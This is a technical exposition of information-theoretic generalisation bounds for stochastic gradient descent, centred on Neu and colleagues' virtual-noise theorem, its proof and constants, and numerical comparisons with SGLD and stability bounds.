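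For a loss between 0 and 1, $R=1/2$ and the bound is $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the parameters can contain at most 0.02 nats of information per training example (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 50,000 examples, the limit is 1,000 nats in total, which is very little for a network with over a million parameters.

Large gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the expected gap. Xu and Raginsky also bounded the expected absolute gap, $\mathbb{E}|L(W)-L_S(W)|$, and the only change to the formula is that $\log 2$ is added to the mutual information.

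### Why the bound is infinite for plain SGD

If SGD starts at a fixed point and takes the examples in a fixed order, the last iterate is a deterministic function of the training set. If the data also come from a continuous distribution, the mutual information between the two is usually infinite, as it was for the sample mean. Shuffling the examples doesn't make it finite. In the one-parameter problem, the last iterate could be any number if the training set is unknown, but knowing the training set narrows it to at most 24 numbers, because the four examples have only 24 possible orders.

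A random Gaussian starting point makes the mutual information in this problem finite, but still too large for a useful bound. At learning rate $1/4$, each step halves the influence of the starting point, so the randomness masking the data shrinks while the data's influence does not. The mutual information grows by about $\log 2$ per step and reaches roughly $n\log 2$ after one pass over $n$ examples, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

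The mutual information is also finite for real images, because they take finitely many values. But if the trained parameters determine the training set, the mutual information equals $n$ times the entropy of a single example, and $n$ again cancels out of the bound.

### Noise during training

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, obtained a finite bound for algorithms that add fresh noise at every step. The main example is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to the ordinary SGD step:

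$$W_{t+1}=W_t+\varepsilon_t-\eta_t\,g(W_t,B_t).$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$ in every coordinate.

The last iterate cannot reveal more about the data than the whole path does. By the chain rule for mutual information, the path's information is the sum of what each step adds, given the steps before it. Once $W_t$ is known, the only new trace of the data in $W_{t+1}$ is a gradient step of length at most $\eta_tC$, with Gaussian noise on top. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the most entropy, and this limits what the step can reveal. With $d$ parameters and $T$ updates,

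$$I(W;S)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{\eta_t^2C^2}{d\,\sigma_t^2}\Big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\eta_t^2C^2}{2\sigma_t^2},$$

and therefore

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\eta_t^2C^2}{\sigma_t^2}}.$$

The loss need not be convex or smooth, and the bound contains no product of expansion factors. The rule for picking examples must not depend on the iterates. With $\eta_t=c/t$ and $\sigma_t=\sqrt{\eta_t}$, a common choice for SGLD, the bound is at most $RC\sqrt{c(\log T+1)/n}$, so it grows very slowly with training time.

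Noise that is actually added to the parameters can make training much worse, though. The MNIST network from the previous section has 18,000 parameters, a learning rate of 0.001 and gradients of length at most about 79 along its training path. Setting $\sigma_t=\sqrt{\eta_t}$ adds a noise vector of length about 4.2 at every step, while the gradient step is at most about 0.079 long. Neu and colleagues note that in practice the noise makes the algorithm underfit its training data. Less noise does less harm, but the bound grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and is infinite at $\sigma=0$. Pensia and colleagues state that their results do not apply to SGD itself.

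### The theorem for plain SGD

Neu and colleagues leave the training run alone and add the noise afterwards, on paper. Their theorem uses three local quantities. For a noise level $\sigma$ and $\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$, they are:

- **Gradient sensitivity**, $\Gamma_\sigma(w)=\mathbb{E}\|\bar g(w+\xi)-\bar g(w)\|^2$: how much noise in the parameters changes the population gradient.
- **Gradient dispersion** around the population gradient, $V_t(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(w,B_t)-\bar g(w)\|^2\,\big|\,W_t=w\big]$. Neu and colleagues call this the local gradient variance.
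- **Value sensitivity**, $\Delta_\sigma(w,s)=\mathbb{E}[L_s(w)-L_s(w+\xi)]$: how much noise changes the average loss on a dataset $s$.

Fix positive numbers $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ before training and let $\sigma_{1:t}^2=\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_{t-1}^2$ be the noise variance accumulated by step $t$. Let $S'$ be a second dataset, independent of $S$. The last iterate of SGD satisfies

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{4R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}}(W_t)+V_t(W_t)\big]}}_{\text{trajectory term}}+\underbrace{\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\sigma_{1:T}}(W_T,S')-\Delta_{\sigma_{1:T}}(W_T,S)\big]\Big|}_{\text{flatness term}}.$$

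The published sum runs to $T$, but SGD reaches $W_T$ after $T-1$ updates, which is how Partohaghighi (2026) counts the steps in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*. The learning rates and the choice of minibatches must not depend on the data or the path. Shuffling and cyclic learning rates are allowed.

The flatness term stands outside the square root, so more training data does not shrink it directly.

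The product $\prod(1+\eta_k\beta)$ from the stability bounds for nonconvex losses does not appear here. It arises in those bounds because a difference between two runs affects all later gradients. In this analysis the noise never enters a gradient, so the variances add up instead of compounding. Statistics of the gradients on the path also replace the Lipschitz constant.

Because minibatch gradients centre on the population gradient only during the first pass over the data, the dispersion $V_t$ is an ordinary variance only then. If $m_t$ is the mean of the minibatch gradient given the history of the run up to step $t$, Partohaghighi splits the dispersion given that history into

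$$\mathbb{E}\|g(W_t,B_t)-m_t\|^2+\|m_t-\bar g(W_t)\|^2.$$

Once SGD has seen all the data and draws minibatches uniformly, $m_t$ is the gradient of the training loss, so the right-hand part is the squared difference between the training gradient and the population gradient. In the one-parameter problem, full-batch training on 1, 2, 3, 6 ends at 3, where the training gradient is 0 and the population gradient is 2. The dispersion there is 4, even though full-batch training has no minibatch noise.

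This helps answer the objection that worst-case stability does not distinguish true labels from random ones. A network that has memorised random labels may have training gradients near zero, and $V_t$ then roughly equals the squared length of the population gradient, which need not be small. The theorem can therefore reflect memorisation in principle. However, computing $V_t$ requires more than the training set.

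### The noisy path

For the proof, define a second path that starts at $\widetilde W_1=W_1$ and follows

$$\widetilde W_{t+1}=\widetilde W_t+\varepsilon_t-\eta_t\,g(W_t,B_t),$$

with independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_t$ of variance $\sigma_t^2$ in each coordinate.

This looks like SGLD, but the gradient comes from the true iterate $W_t$, where SGLD would use the noisy one. As a result the noisy path is the real path plus accumulated noise:

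$$\widetilde W_t=W_t+\xi_t,\qquad\xi_t=\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{1:t}^2I).$$

For example, SGD on 1, 2, 3, 6 at learning rate $1/4$ visits 0, 0.5, 1.25, 2.125 and 4.0625. If the noise draws are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the virtual path is 0, 0.8, 1.45, 2.525 and 4.5625, ending 0.5 above the true last iterate. SGLD with the same draws would end at 4.275, because it computes its gradients at the noisy iterates, so later steps partly cancel the earlier noise.

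Since $\widetilde W_T$ contains Gaussian noise, its mutual information with the training set can be finite, and the Xu and Raginsky bound applies to it:

$$|\mathrm{gen}(\widetilde W_T)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{n}I(\widetilde W_T;S)}.$$

Two things remain: bounding this mutual information, and getting back from $\widetilde W_T$ to $W_T$.

### Comparing one step at a time

Mutual information compares the distribution of $\widetilde W_T$ given the training set $S$ with its distribution when $S$ is unknown. To represent the second distribution, Neu and colleagues introduce a "ghost" run with an independent dataset $S'$, its own minibatches and its own noise. Its path $\widetilde W_t'$ has the same distribution as $\widetilde W_t$ does when $S$ is unknown.

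As in the proof for SGLD, the information in the last point is at most the information in the whole noisy path, and the chain rule breaks the latter into steps:

$$I(\widetilde W_T;S)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P_{\widetilde W_{t+1}|\widetilde W_{1:t},S}\,\big\|\,P_{\widetilde W_{t+1}|\widetilde W_{1:t}}\big)\Big].$$

Each term measures how much the training set helps to predict the next noisy point, given the noisy path up to time $t$.

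A lemma turns these relative entropies into distances. If $\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$ is independent of $X$ and $Y$, then

$$D(P_{X+\varepsilon}\|P_{Y+\varepsilon})\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2.$$

For fixed points $x$ and $y$, this is an equality, the formula for the relative entropy between two Gaussians with the same variance. Random $X$ and $Y$ give mixtures of such Gaussians, and mixing cannot raise the relative entropy above the average over the pairs. The inequality can be very loose. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are independent with the same distribution, the left side is zero but the right side is usually positive.

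Now suppose the actual run and the ghost run have the same noisy path up to time $t$. Their next noisy points differ only through the gradients $G_t=g(W_t,B_t)$ and $G_t'=g(W_t',B_t')$ and the fresh noise. By the lemma, the relative entropy at this step is at most

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}\|G_t-G_t'\|^2.$$

### Where the gradient sensitivity comes from

The two runs share a noisy position $\widetilde W_t$, but their true iterates, $\widetilde W_t-\xi_t$ and $\widetilde W_t-\xi_t'$, are different. Their gradients can therefore differ even if both minibatches are typical of the data.

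To separate the two effects, compare each gradient with the population gradient at the shared position. For the actual run,

$$G_t-\bar g(\widetilde W_t)=\big[g(W_t,B_t)-\bar g(W_t)\big]+\big[\bar g(W_t)-\bar g(W_t+\xi_t)\big].$$

The left bracket compares a minibatch with the whole population at the true iterate, and the right one measures how far the population gradient moves when the noise shifts the parameters. Since $\|a+b\|^2\le2\|a\|^2+2\|b\|^2$,

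$$\mathbb{E}\|G_t-\bar g(\widetilde W_t)\|^2\le2\,\mathbb{E}[V_t(W_t)]+2\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}}(W_t)].$$

The same holds for the ghost run, because its path has the same distribution. The $\Gamma$ term equals the average over Gaussian noise in the definition only because $\xi_t$ is independent of $W_t$, which is true when the noise is not used in training.

Combining the two runs gives the mutual information bound that Neu and colleagues state:

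$$I(\widetilde W_T;S)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{2\eta_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}}(W_t)+V_t(W_t)\big].$$

### Returning to the true last iterate

The flatness term pays for the return. Written out,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\sigma_{1:T}}(W_T,S')-\Delta_{\sigma_{1:T}}(W_T,S)\big]=\mathrm{gen}(W_T)-\mathrm{gen}(\widetilde W_T),$$

so it is exactly the amount by which noise changes the generalisation gap. Adding its absolute value to the bound for $\widetilde W_T$ completes the proof.

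"Flatness" is a slightly generous name for this quantity. For small noise it is about

$$\frac{\sigma_{1:T}^2}{2}\,\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L(W_T)-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_S(W_T)\big]\Big|,$$

where the trace adds up the diagonal of each Hessian. If both losses are flat around $W_T$, the term is small, which is why Neu and colleagues see modest support here for the old idea that flat minima generalise. But the term is also small at a sharp minimum, provided the test loss is as sharp as the training loss.

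### The constant

The displayed proof gives a larger constant than the one in the theorem. Write $e_t=G_t-\bar g(\widetilde W_t)$ for the actual run and $e_t'$ for the ghost run. The proof uses $\|e_t-e_t'\|^2\le2\|e_t\|^2+2\|e_t'\|^2$. Each of the two expected squares is at most $2(V_t+\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}})$, so the right-hand side is at most $8(V_t+\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}})$ in expectation. Multiplying by $\eta_t^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ gives $4\eta_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ per step, twice the stated constant. The theorem would then have $8R^2$ inside the square root, whereas the August 2021 version of the paper, typeset for the conference proceedings, has $4R^2$.

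The smaller constant is correct, and the ghost argument needs only a small repair. Given the noisy path, and averaging over the training set, $e_t$ and $e_t'$ are independent and have the same distribution. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\|e_t-e_t'\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\mathbb{E}[e_t\,|\,\widetilde W_{1:t}]\big\|^2\le2\,\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2\le4\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_t(W_t)+\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}}(W_t)\big].$$

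The first doubling in the published proof was unnecessary. Without it, each step costs $2\eta_t^2/\sigma_t^2$, as the result says.

Dropping the ghost improves the result further. Replacing the second distribution in the chain rule with any other that does not depend on $S$ can only increase the sum, so the proof can use any such distribution that is convenient. Partohaghighi uses a Gaussian centred on $\widetilde W_t-\eta_t\bar g(\widetilde W_t)$, a noisy step along the population gradient. The squared distance is then $\eta_t^2\|e_t\|^2$, and the calculation above gives terms half as large as the published ones, although Partohaghighi's proposition keeps the factor 2.

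| Comparison in the proof | Cost per step, times $\mathbb{E}[\Gamma+V]$ | Constant inside the root |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost run, as displayed | $4\eta_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ | $8R^2$ |
| Ghost run, without the extra doubling | $2\eta_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ | $4R^2$ |
| Population-gradient step | $\eta_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ | $2R^2$ |

The published constant $4R^2$ is therefore safe, and it is the natural one to use when comparing the theorem with later results. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2 in the trajectory term, which matters little next to the other sources of looseness.

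### Why SGLD has no sensitivity term

For SGLD, the same technique gives

$$\mathrm{gen}\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}[V_t(W_t)]}.$$

Here the algorithm itself adds the noise. The path up to time $t$ therefore determines the point $W_t$ where the algorithm computes its next gradient, and the comparison step can use $\bar g(W_t)$. The noise has to mask only the difference between the minibatch gradient and the population gradient, so $\Gamma$ does not appear. There is no flatness term either, because the algorithm returns the noisy parameters and the proof does not have to remove the noise. The bound of Pensia and colleagues has the same form, with $C^2$ in place of the dispersion.

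In plain SGD, the noise hides the true parameters. The gradient is computed at those parameters, so it reveals some information about them and about the data that led to them. The sensitivity term accounts for this information.

SGLD avoids the sensitivity terms in the bound, but its noise can increase the training loss. Neu and colleagues suggest that, in a sense, the sensitivity terms move into the training error, because noisy training converges more slowly or diverges where gradients react strongly to noise. It is unclear in general whether SGD or SGLD ends up with the lower test loss. Someone running SGLD also has to commit to a noise level, and a bad choice spoils the model, whereas virtual noise can be changed freely because it doesn't affect the model.

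### How much noise to assume

More virtual noise hides each step better but moves $\widetilde W_T$ further from $W_T$. The trajectory term falls and the flatness term usually rises.

The one-parameter problem shows both the trade-off and the looseness of the information bound. Suppose $n=4$, with one pass at learning rate $1/4$ and the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ at each of the four steps. The population gradient is $2(w-2)$, so $\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}}=4(t-1)\sigma^2$, and the dispersion is 16 throughout. The bound on the mutual information is $3+8/\sigma^2$. Everything is Gaussian, so the mutual information can also be computed exactly.

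| Noise variance per step | Exact $I(\widetilde W_T;S)$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.92 | 131 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

If the noise variance is the same at every step, the bound never falls below 3, however large the variance is. The sensitivity term sets this minimum, because the accumulated noise changes the gradients in the same proportion as the fresh noise hides them. Increasing the variance over time lowers the bound. If the variance starts at 16 and grows tenfold at each step, the sensitivity term contributes 0.16 instead of 3, and the whole bound is 0.30.

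More extreme schedules of this kind bring the bound on the information arbitrarily close to zero. The flatness term is zero because noise raises the training and test losses by the same amount here. The theorem would then seem to prove that the gap is zero, but it is 1.875.

The subgaussian condition prevents this. The theorem needs one $R$ that works at every $w$, because $\widetilde W_T$ can land anywhere. No such $R$ exists in this problem, even if all the data lie between 0 and 10, because the range of the loss $(w-z)^2$ over those data grows like $20|w|$. The theorem does apply if the loss is bounded, but its bound becomes trivial when the noise is very large. The noisy model's gap then tends to zero and the flatness term tends to the original model's gap, so the bound reduces to the statement that the original gap is no larger than itself.

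### Why the noise level must be fixed in advance

The theorem holds for every sequence $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ chosen without looking at the path. The left side of the inequality does not depend on the noise, so the bound can be applied with the sequence that makes the right side smallest, even if that sequence is not known in advance. Because both sides are averages over all training sets, the best sequence may depend on the data distribution and on how SGD behaves on average, but it has to be the same for every training set.

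If the noise level depends on the path, the size of the noise gives information about the training set. Suppose a rule sets the noise level to 0.1 after training on one dataset and 1 after training on another. A large jump in the noisy path is then evidence that the second dataset was used. The lemma also no longer applies, because it compares two Gaussians with the same variance, and an observer who doesn't know the training set doesn't know which variance to use.

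Partohaghighi works out the price. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance of the noise that the proof adds and $\Sigma_t^{\mathrm{ref}}$ the covariance that the comparison distribution uses. Each step then costs an extra

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_t^{\mathrm{ref}})^{-1}\Sigma_t\big)-d+\log\frac{\det\Sigma_t^{\mathrm{ref}}}{\det\Sigma_t}\Big].$$

This term is zero if the actual and reference variances agree, but any mismatch adds up over all the parameters. If the actual variance is 10 per cent higher than the reference variance in every coordinate, the term is 0.0023 nats per parameter, or 42 nats per step for the 18,000-parameter MNIST network. A guarantee of 0.1 with 60,000 examples allows 1,200 nats in total, so this mismatch alone would exceed that limit within 29 steps.

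In Partohaghighi's theorem, the noise at step $t$ may depend on earlier iterates and minibatches, but not on the current minibatch. The extra penalty disappears if the comparison can use the same covariance without access to the training data. This holds for a fixed schedule, a schedule that depends on randomness independent of the data, and a rule that can be computed from the noisy path alone. Neu and colleagues had also foreseen that adaptive noise makes it harder to argue that the flatness term is small, because the final noise then depends on $W_T$ and $S$.

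A similar restriction applies to the learning rate. The theorem covers cutting it after a fixed number of steps, but not cutting it when the training loss stops falling. Neu and colleagues expected that more careful conditioning could extend the theorem to common adaptive methods such as Adam, which scales each parameter's step by its past gradients, but they did not do this.

### Noise with different sizes in different directions

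Noise of equal size in every coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying one parameter by 1,000 and dividing it by 1,000 inside the model changes no prediction, but it changes how much a given amount of noise matters. Neu and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which $\varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_t)$ for any fixed positive definite matrices $\Sigma_t$. Write $\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2=x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ and $\Sigma_{1:t}=\Sigma_1+\dots+\Sigma_{t-1}$. With $\xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_{1:t})$, the trajectory term becomes

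$$\sqrt{\frac{4R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\bar g(W_t+\xi_t)-\bar g(W_t)\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}^2+\|g(W_t,B_t)-\bar g(W_t)\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}^2\Big]},$$

and the flatness term uses noise with covariance $\Sigma_{1:T}$. The proof is the same, because the relative entropy between two Gaussians with a common covariance $\Sigma$ is $\frac12\|x-y\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2$.

The gain from unequal noise depends on whether the gradients vary most in directions of high or low curvature. Take an example with two directions and no sensitivity term. Let the gradient dispersion be 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and let each unit of noise variance add 1 to the flatness term in the first and 100 in the second. With the flatness term fixed at $F$, equal noise gives a dispersion sum of $101^2/F=10{,}201/F$. The best unequal noise has a hundred times more variance in the first direction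 and gives $400/F$, about 25 times less, which makes the trajectory term about five times smaller. If each unit of noise variance instead added 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, equal noise would already be optimal.

The same freedom can reduce the dependence on the number of parameters $d$ in large models. With equal noise in every coordinate, the standard smoothness estimates of the sensitivity and flatness terms grow in proportion to $d$, even if most directions have no effect on the loss.

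### The bound covers the whole path

The proof loosens the bound in its first step, when it replaces the information in $\widetilde W_T$ with the information in the whole noisy path. In the one-parameter problem, the last iterate is a single number that depends only weakly on early examples, whereas the path has four steps and records each example separately. When the noise is small, halving its standard deviation adds $\log2$ to the information in the last point but $4\log2$ to the information in the path, and the difference grows with more steps.

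This also makes the method flexible. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues covers any function of the iterates, including averages. They treat momentum by joining the parameters and the velocity into one vector of length $2d$ and adding noise to both halves, which doubles their bound on the mutual information. Neu and colleagues use the same technique to extend their theorem to momentum and averaged iterates.

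The extension brings no improvement for averaging, even though averaging is known to stabilise SGD in several settings. Neu and colleagues called this an inherent limitation of the technique, most likely a consequence of that first step, and did not expect a simple fix. The bound is no smaller for a path on which later training erases the influence of early examples.

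## What the bound gives in numbers

The 2021 theorem depends on averages along the training path, which are unknown before training. To gauge their size, Neu and colleagues assume that the loss on every example is $\beta$-smooth everywhere and that single-example gradients have variance at most $v$ around the population gradient. SGD uses each example once, in batches of size $b$, with a constant learning rate $\eta$. The virtual noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every step.

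### A corollary for smooth losses

By step $t$ the accumulated noise has variance $(t-1)\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ coordinates, so its expected squared length is $d(t-1)\sigma^2$. Smoothness limits how much the gradient can change over that distance:

$$\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}}(W_t)\le\beta^2d\,(t-1)\,\sigma^2.$$

The examples in each minibatch are new to SGD, so averaging their $b$ gradients divides the variance by $b$, and the dispersion is at most $v/b$. In the flatness term, the slope of the loss contributes nothing on average because the noise has mean zero. Smoothness limits what remains to $\beta dT\sigma^2/2$ on the training data and the same on the test data. Adding up the steps, and ignoring the difference between $T$ and $T-1$, gives

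$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{4R^2\eta^2T}{n}\Big(\frac{\beta^2dT}{2}+\frac{v}{b\sigma^2}\Big)}+\beta dT\sigma^2.$$

This is Corollary 2 of the 2021 paper, which leaves out the constants.

The noise variance has cancelled from the sensitivity part, $\beta^2dT/2$, just as in the one-parameter problem. Only the dispersion and flatness parts still depend on $\sigma$. Splitting the square root and choosing the best $\sigma^2$ for those two parts gives

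$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt2\,R\beta\,\eta T\sqrt{\frac dn}+3\left(\frac{R^2(\eta T)^2\,v\beta d}{bn}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For fixed $d$, this formula gives the rates in the paper. With small batches and $\eta=1/n$, $\eta T$ stays constant as $n$ grows. The sensitivity part then shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and the rest like $n^{-1/3}$, so the bound has order $n^{-1/3}$. The best noise variance $\sigma^2$ has order $n^{-4/3}$.

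The paper prints $\sigma=\Theta(n^{-4/3})$ here, which must be a typo for $\sigma^2=\Theta(n^{-4/3})$. With this correction, the dispersion and flatness parts both have order $n^{-1/3}$, as the paper states. As printed, $\sigma^2$ would have order $n^{-8/3}$, and the dispersion part would grow like $n^{1/3}$.

With a batch size $b$ of order $\sqrt n$, one pass takes about $\sqrt n$ steps. A learning rate of $1/\sqrt n$ again keeps $\eta T$ constant, and the whole bound has order $n^{-1/2}$. The printed noise level, $\sigma$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, is correct in this case. Larger batches do not improve the rate further, because the sensitivity part does not depend on $b$.

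The bound fails at the classic small-batch learning rate of $1/\sqrt n$, because the product $\eta T$ grows like $\sqrt n$ and the sensitivity part stays at $\sqrt2R\beta\sqrt d$ however large $n$ is. For convex smooth losses, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ at the same learning rate. Neu and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are far from tight in general.

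### A million examples

Suppose $n$ is one million and $R$, $\beta$, $\eta T$, $v$ and $b$ are all 1. A loss between 0 and 2 has $R=1$. Its generalisation gap can't exceed 2, so any bound above 2 is vacuous.

| | Ten million parameters | Ten parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity part, published constant | 4.5 | 0.0045 |
| Sensitivity part, constant from the displayed proof | 6.3 | 0.0063 |
| Whole bound at the best constant noise, published constant | 8.3 | 0.065 |

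With the constant from the displayed proof, the sensitivity part is $2R\beta\eta T\sqrt{d/n}$. For ten million parameters, this part alone makes the bound vacuous whichever constant is used, and no constant noise level can reduce it.

A noise schedule that grows during training reduces it, as in the one-parameter problem. But for a given total noise variance, constant noise minimises the dispersion part, and even then the dispersion and flatness parts add up to at least 6.5. So no schedule with equal noise in all coordinates makes this bound useful.

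With these values the bound depends only on the ratio $d/n$, so it is again a matter of counting parameters. For the million examples, it falls below 2 when the model has fewer than about 220,000 parameters, or about 0.22 per example. The image classifier of Zhang and colleagues had 33 parameters per training image.

The assumption $\beta\eta T=1$ is also generous. For Kuzborskij and Lampert's MNIST network, $\beta$ is at least 1,692. One pass over 60,000 images, with one image per step and a learning rate of 0.001, gives $\eta T=60$, so $\beta\eta T$ exceeds 100,000. With 18,000 parameters and a loss between 0 and 1, the sensitivity part is about 39,000.

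Stability does far better in the ten-million-parameter example. If the loss is also 1-Lipschitz, the nonconvex recursion of Hardt and colleagues gives

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\frac{2C^2}{\beta n}\big(e^{\beta\eta T}-1\big)\approx3.4\times10^{-6},$$

whatever the number of parameters. The expansion factor does little damage while $\beta\eta T$ is near 1. The comparison reverses for long training of small models. At $\beta\eta T=20$ with ten parameters, the stability bound is about 970 and the information bound is below 0.6. Linear growth in training time is a real advantage of the 2021 theorem, but the factor $\sqrt d$ cancels it for large networks.

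### Local curvature

The factor $\beta^2d$ assumes that the loss curves as sharply as possible in every direction at every step. A second-order approximation, which is not in the 2021 paper, shows what local measurements could change. If $H_t$ is the Hessian of the test loss at $W_t$, small noise $\xi$ changes the population gradient by about $H_t\xi$, so

$$\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}}(W_t)\approx(t-1)\,\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(H_t^2),$$

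and the sensitivity part becomes

$$2R\eta\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t}(t-1)\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}(H_t^2)}.$$

The trace of $H_t^2$ is the sum of the squares of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. Late steps count most because more noise has accumulated by then, and the second half of training carries three quarters of the weight. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's stability theorem, the early steps counted most.

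Suppose ten of the ten million eigenvalues are 1 and the others are 0.001. The ten sharp directions add 10 to the trace of $H^2$, and the others together add another 10. The sensitivity part falls from 4.5 to about 0.006.

The flatness term depends on the eigenvalues themselves, and the ten million small ones add up to 10,000. The term compares the traces on test and training data, so much of this sum may cancel. If the training loss were completely flat, nothing would cancel, but the best noise level would still give a total bound of about 0.52, which is no longer vacuous.

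But that noise vector would have length about 18, while SGD travels a distance of at most 1 in this example, where gradients have length 1. A Hessian measured on the path may be a poor guide to the loss that far away, so the quadratic approximation could easily fail. Reducing the noise to length 1 raises the dispersion part to 6.3.

Using different amounts of noise in different directions could avoid the long jump. If the gradients of different examples differed only in the ten sharp directions, the proof could put nearly all the noise there, and the result would be close to the ten-parameter column of the table. The noise covariance must be fixed in advance, so those directions would have to stay roughly the same throughout training and across training sets.

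### Batch size, learning rate and training time

The optimised bound depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of steps $T$ only through their product $\eta T$. Doubling $\eta T$ increases the bound by a factor between 1.6 and 2.

The effect of batch size depends on whether the learning rate changes with it. Over one pass at a fixed learning rate, batches ten times as large mean a tenth as many steps, and the whole bound falls tenfold, though much of that drop comes from training less. If the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size, $\eta T$ and the sensitivity part stay the same, and the rest falls by a factor of only 2.2. In the ten-parameter example, the two parts are equal at a batch size of about 3,000, and beyond that larger batches help less and less.

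Neu and colleagues point out that a bound that improves with batch size contradicts the common observation that large batches generalise worse. The contradiction may be milder than it looks, because the formula holds $\beta$ and $v$ fixed, whereas a different batch size can lead SGD to a region with different curvature and gradient dispersion. The full theorem would account for such a change if someone measured it, but it does not predict which region SGD will reach.

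### After the first pass

Corollary 2 applies only to a single pass over the data, because the estimate $V_t\le v/b$ requires examples that have not yet influenced the parameters. On later passes, the dispersion is no longer an ordinary variance, and increasing the batch size does not reduce the part that comes from the difference between the training and population gradients.

The proof would allow a reference point other than the population gradient. Neu and colleagues mention using a mean that accounts for what the current parameters reveal about the data. This would make $V_t$ more like an ordinary variance, but the sensitivity term would then measure changes in that conditional mean, which is much harder to interpret.

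Reusing data can also abruptly worsen SGD's actual performance. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) studies convex Lipschitz losses that need not be smooth. With learning rate $1/\sqrt n$, one pass brings the test loss within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best possible. The paper constructs problems with a number of parameters proportional to $n$ where a second pass at the same learning rate leaves the test loss a constant amount above the best. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess test loss has order $1/(\eta T)+\eta\sqrt T$.

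In their construction, SGD stores information about the examples during the first pass, and this information makes later gradients move the iterate towards an overfitted solution. For smooth convex losses, the bound of Hardt and colleagues still limits the gap to $4C^2/\sqrt n$ after two passes at this learning rate. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the exact multi-pass rates for smooth losses open.

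### Averaging the iterates

Averaging the iterates changes the 2021 bound by at most a constant factor. The trajectory term is the same as for the last iterate, because the proof counts the information in the whole path in both cases.

Averaging the iterates gives a small gain in the flatness term. The noise in the average has a variance of about $T\sigma^2/3$ per coordinate, compared with $T\sigma^2$ in the last iterate. If the curvature is similar at both points, retuning $\sigma$ reduces the dispersion and flatness terms together by a factor of $3^{1/3}\approx1.4$. The sensitivity term and the rates do not change.

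Even an exact bound on the gap might not show the benefit of averaging. In the one-parameter problem at learning rate $1/2$, the average of the iterates, excluding the starting point, is the sample mean. It has the same gap as the last iterate but a much lower test loss.

### From the gap to the test loss

If $w^\star$ minimises the test loss, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(W_T)]-L(w^\star)=\mathrm{gen}+\mathbb{E}\big[L_S(W_T)-L_S(w^\star)\big].$$

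So a bound on test loss also needs a guarantee that the last iterate fits the training data well. Such guarantees exist for convex problems. Attia and colleagues cover one shuffled pass, with one example per step, in the interpolation regime, where a single parameter vector minimises the loss on every example. With $D$ for the distance from the starting point to that vector, they prove

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_S(W_T)-L_S(w^\star)\big]\le\frac{9D^2}{\eta(2-\beta\eta)T^{1-\beta\eta/2}}+\frac{4\beta^2\eta D^2}{T}.$$

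For small learning rates, the right-hand side is about $4.5D^2/(\eta T)$. It shrinks only if $\eta T$ grows, but Corollary 2 gets its $n^{-1/3}$ rate by keeping $\eta T$ constant.

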